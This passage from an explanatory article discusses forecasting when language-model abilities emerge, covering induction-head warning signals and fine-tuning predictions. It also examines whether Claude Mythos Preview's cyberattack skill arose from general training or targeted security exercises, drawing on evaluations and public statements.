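A prediction counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. This is less strict than it sounds, because in the invented scaling law used earlier, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes an increase from 10 billion parameters to about 21 billion. Many of the predictions were closer than 0.1, but the leads are also somewhat overstated because Snell's group chose them knowing the answer. On GSM8K, a prediction based on better models than those behind the earliest successful prediction narrowly failed, and someone forecasting a real model wouldn't know in advance which prediction to trust.

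The group also tried the method on a harder case, the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of them, and even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing this would require a larger model trained on the same data, which Meta never released.

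For tasks on which current models already do better than chance, OpenAI has predicted the performance of a model trained with about 1,000 times as much computation as the models used to make the prediction. Snell and colleagues' lead of two to four times is small by comparison, but it is an advance on having no method. They don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or it may reveal an ability that was already there. They also assume that each training run is representative, but Zhao's results suggest that another random seed might have given a different answer.

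### Forecasting when induction appears

Snell's method predicts which models will have an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) instead tries to predict when a single network will acquire one during training. The forecast uses the circuit that Olsson's group described, in which an induction head depends on a previous-token head. The appearance of the previous-token head might therefore help predict when the induction head will form.

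Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different seeds. A network counted as having induction once repeating a random sequence lowered its loss by at least 2. A drop of 2 makes the correct token about seven times as likely. The networks reached this threshold between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when an early head's attention to previous tokens passed a fixed level.

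The order in which the alarms went off almost matched the order in which induction appeared. Rank correlation measures this kind of agreement, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between a network's two ranks and there are n networks without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Howe reports a rank correlation of 0.977, which for 30 networks corresponds to a typical difference of about two places. The median warning came 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening.

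Howe used 15 of the 30 networks to set the width of the forecast, then predicted a 300-step interval for each of the other 15. All 15 predictions were correct, and they were much more informative than predicting the full range of 1,750 steps for every network. The same rule, fixed in advance, was also right for all ten networks of a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

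A useful alarm must also not go off when the ability isn't coming. The alarm never went off in ten runs on a language without repeated passages, where induction had no use. Howe then designed a language in which attention to the previous token was useful for its own sake, and blocked induction from forming. The alarm went off in all ten of these runs. A combined rule that required an early improvement in copying as well as the previous-token signal gave no false alarms in all 33 runs without induction, although this result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

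The 975-step warning also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, more than doubled the gap. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear after 1.11 to 1.36 times as many steps as the alarm. This prediction was correct for all five networks in a new test, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted range is from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the spread among the original 30 networks.

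There are also reasons to be cautious about the source. The paper is a preprint dated July 2026 by a single author, Howe, who lists a Gmail address and no institution. All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions before the tests, but in a personal public code repository rather than an independent registry. The reference list gives the wrong co-authors for Snell's paper, a minor error but a reason to check the rest. But Howe reports many failed predictions, and the experiments need little enough hardware that others could repeat them.

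Howe also claims that public models cannot be used to test forecasts for individual seeds, because each setting has only one run. But Baherwani's group used ten seeds per size of Pythia. Those runs might still be unsuitable for testing forecasts of induction, which appears between two consecutive saved copies of a model, but they could be used to test forecasts of abilities that develop later.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and simple abilities. Nobody has shown that abilities much harder than copying a string, such as planning a cyberattack, depend on one or two identifiable circuits. A company training a very large model usually has a single run, so it can't compare seeds or measure how often a sign gives a false alarm in matching runs where the ability never appears. It also doesn't know of an early sign like the previous-token head for most abilities that would worry it.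 Predicting by fine-tuning doesn't require such a sign, but Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for AI agents, whose tasks combine many skills.

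## Abilities nobody set out to train, and a model's skill in computer security

A company might worry about a model learning to plan a cyberattack partly because this could happen without anyone intending it. Many people call an ability "emergent" if the developers did not aim for it, even if small models also have it or it appears gradually. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, had developed this skill without the company aiming for it. Outsiders have had great difficulty checking this claim.

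### The Stanford definition

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a report by more than 100 researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" and defined a system's behaviour as emergent if it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". By this definition, GPT-2's ability to translate was emergent because the model acquired it through training, partly from scraps of French that OpenAI had tried to remove. MYCIN's skill at choosing drugs was explicitly constructed, since specialists supplied its rules.

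Bommasani and colleagues describe the recent history of AI as a series of steps in which developers specified less and less. With machine learning, programs learned from examples how to do a task. With deep learning, they also learned the features that researchers had previously designed by hand. With foundation models, more advanced abilities emerged, such as in-context learning.

This definition is very broad because it includes cases where developers chose the task but not how the system does it. DeepMind trained a network to score points in Breakout, and the network learned to dig a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel counts as emergent, even though DeepMind wanted the network to be able to play Breakout. GPT-2's ability to translate is a stronger case, because nobody had chosen translation as a task. Anthropic makes this stronger kind of claim about Mythos Preview.

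An ability can also be expected without being a target of training. Bommasani and colleagues write that in-context learning in GPT-3 was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Training did reward GPT-3 only for predicting text, but OpenAI probably anticipated the ability, because it built GPT-3 largely to test whether a bigger model would be better at taking its task from a prompt. The developers of the video model Veo 3 may also have expected its ability to detect edges, though they didn't explicitly train it for this.

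The Stanford group thought abilities nobody had set out to train mattered more because so many products use the same few models. If a foundation model's abilities are unknown, so are some of the abilities of the products built on it.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose language model. It gave access only to selected companies and software developers so that they could fix important programs before similar models became widely available.

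Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws was 27 years old. The researchers write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at repairing flaws.

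Mythos Preview's testers preferred unknown vulnerabilities because the model could not have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Its discovery of such flaws is good evidence that it did more than repeat published answers. But it is little evidence of how the model was trained, since a model that had practised on thousands of known flaws might also find new ones.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The first row comes from a test by Anthropic, which ran several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 and left out some of the browser's normal defences.

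| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated attacks completed, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on a separate set of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. The AI Security Institute warns that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended system.

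As with exact-match scoring, counting only complete attacks makes the change look more sudden than it was, since the average number of steps rose by only about a third.

### How large the improvement was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure skill at writing exploits, so the result is strong evidence of a jump in that skill.

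The evidence about finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

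Mythos's size could explain its seven-month lead without any special training in security. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so one would expect it to be above the trend for that reason alone.

### The case for targeted training

The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested another explanation in a blog post soon after the announcement. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software, and that this produced most of the improvement. He calls the argument highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

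His first reason is that security suits reinforcement learning very well. Training needs many varied exercises and an easy way to score them. Models can practise on a huge amount of free software, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic also already had most of the tools it needed, because it trained its models on programming tasks in isolated test environments and regularly tested their security skills as part of its safety checks.

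Millidge also argues from the uneven gains of Mythos Preview, which improved enormously in security, substantially in programming and less in most other areas. He thinks that making a model larger brings broad but modest gains, while a sharp rise in one skill usually means that the developers worked on that skill, as he thinks they had already done with programming and mathematics olympiads. Ng similarly holds that progress now depends on preparing models for one field after another.

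The argument from suitability is fairly convincing, but it shows only that Anthropic could have trained the model this way. The argument from uneven gains is weaker. Writing an exploit takes many steps that all have to work, so a modest general improvement can sharply increase complete successes. Long programming tasks should show a similar effect. Millidge saw smaller gains there, but earlier models may already have been good enough at them to leave less room for improvement.

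Results from another company don't show whether the skill is a by-product of general progress either. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in the institute's tests, and that the institute regards such skills as a by-product of general gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more cautious, saying that further increases could follow quickly *if* the skill is a by-product. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because two companies would reach a similar level whether general progress brought the skill or both had trained their models on security exercises, much as Google and OpenAI both prepared models for the mathematical olympiad.

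### What "not explicitly trained" could mean

Anthropic's statement has at least three possible meanings, and only some of them conflict with Millidge's account.

Mythos Preview's training data evidently included a good deal about computer security. Carlini and colleagues credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", and report that in a few tests Mythos Preview referred to published explanations of how to exploit a flaw. They can't have meant their claim in its strongest sense, that the training data contained nothing about security.

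The statement could instead mean that no training exercise rewarded the model for finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. This is the most natural reading, since the researchers attribute the skill to general improvements. If the statement is true in this sense, Millidge is wrong. But it is hard to say exactly which exercises count. For example, an exercise might give the model a program that crashes on certain inputs and reward the model for fixing it. The model has to work out how an input causes the crash, which is also part of finding a vulnerability. Engineers might disagree about whether this is ordinary programming practice or security training.

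The weakest meaning of Anthropic's statement is that nobody aimed to make the model good at attacks. Anthropic could then have included security exercises to improve the model's defensive work and regarded its skill at attacking as a side effect. Millidge would be largely right about the cause, and the statement would still be literally true.

Anthropic could clear this up by publishing a list of the exercises, but its published account is much less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Its section on the training process mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" but lists no tasks.

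The public summaries that the EU's AI Act requires are also too general to answer the question. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including software code, mathematical data and prompts used in reinforcement learning. It doesn't specify whether any of those prompts contained instructions to break into a program.

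There are sensible reasons not to publish the exercises, which are valuable to competitors and, in this case, might help somebody build a dangerous model. But without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether Mythos Preview's skill is emergent in the Stanford sense. The size-based definition from 2022 is easier to apply, because anyone with access to a family of models can test them.

### Models that Anthropic kept away from security tasks

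Two later models, Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8, offer a better comparison. In the Opus 5 announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it had "intentionally avoided" training either model on security tasks. This is more specific than its statement about Mythos Preview.

Both models had considerable security skills anyway. On a benchmark that requires a model to carry out an entire simulated attack, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 29.2%, according to scores that Epoch AI collected. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, a model can get more than half of Mythos Preview's score without practising such tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a further improvement over Opus 4.8 and says that this "likely reflects general capability gains".

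Opus 5 also provides some support for Millidge. On many general tests, it was about as good as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and according to the announcement it came close at finding vulnerabilities. But it was far behind at exploiting them. Such a large gap in one skill between two otherwise similar models would be surprising if general ability were all that mattered. Security exercises in the training of Mythos 5 would explain the gap.

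The gap could have other explanations, because the models may differ in size, data and much else. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that, while training Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to reduce that model's security skills in particular. If it did something similar with Opus 5, the gap would overstate what security exercises added to Mythos 5. Some of Opus 5's training data also came from unreleased Anthropic models, which may have passed on things they had learned about security. That could make Opus 5 look better than general training alone would make it.

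These comparisons suggest that general training produces considerable security skill, especially at finding vulnerabilities. They don't show how much of Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general training.

### A comparison that would decide

A company with a suitable pretrained model could separate the two explanations as follows:

1. Make several copies of the model and divide them into two groups.
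2. Give both groups the same amount of reinforcement learning on programming, reasoning and long tasks. For one group, include security exercises. For the other, replace these with equally difficult programming exercises that have nothing to do with security.
3. Test every copy on vulnerabilities that nobody had discovered when the training data was collected, and record the steps completed as well as complete successes.

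Suppose the original model succeeds 2% of the time, the group trained without security exercises 20%, and the group trained with them 50%. The general training added 18 points and the security exercises another 30, so most of the improvement came from targeted training. If both groups scored about 50%, Anthropic's explanation would be right for that model. Each group needs several copies of the model because two networks with the same training can differ greatly in what they learn, as Zhao's experiments with random seeds showed.

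This would not measure the effect of everything the model had read about security during pretraining. For that, the company would have to pretrain another model without such material, which would be very expensive. Deciding what to remove would also be hard, since a lot of ordinary writing about programming discusses bugs and how to fix them.

Letting an independent auditor read the list of training exercises would take far fewer resources. The auditor could establish whether Mythos Preview had practised attacking software, and nothing dangerous would have to be published. However, the auditor could not establish from the list how much the practice had helped.

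Researchers outside Anthropic could run the comparison on a model that anyone can download. Millidge expects that existing models of this kind could reach a similar level of skill within a year if trained on the right exercises. If he is right, targeted training is enough to produce the skill, though Anthropic might still have produced it another way. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the downloaded model might be too weak to benefit from the exercises.
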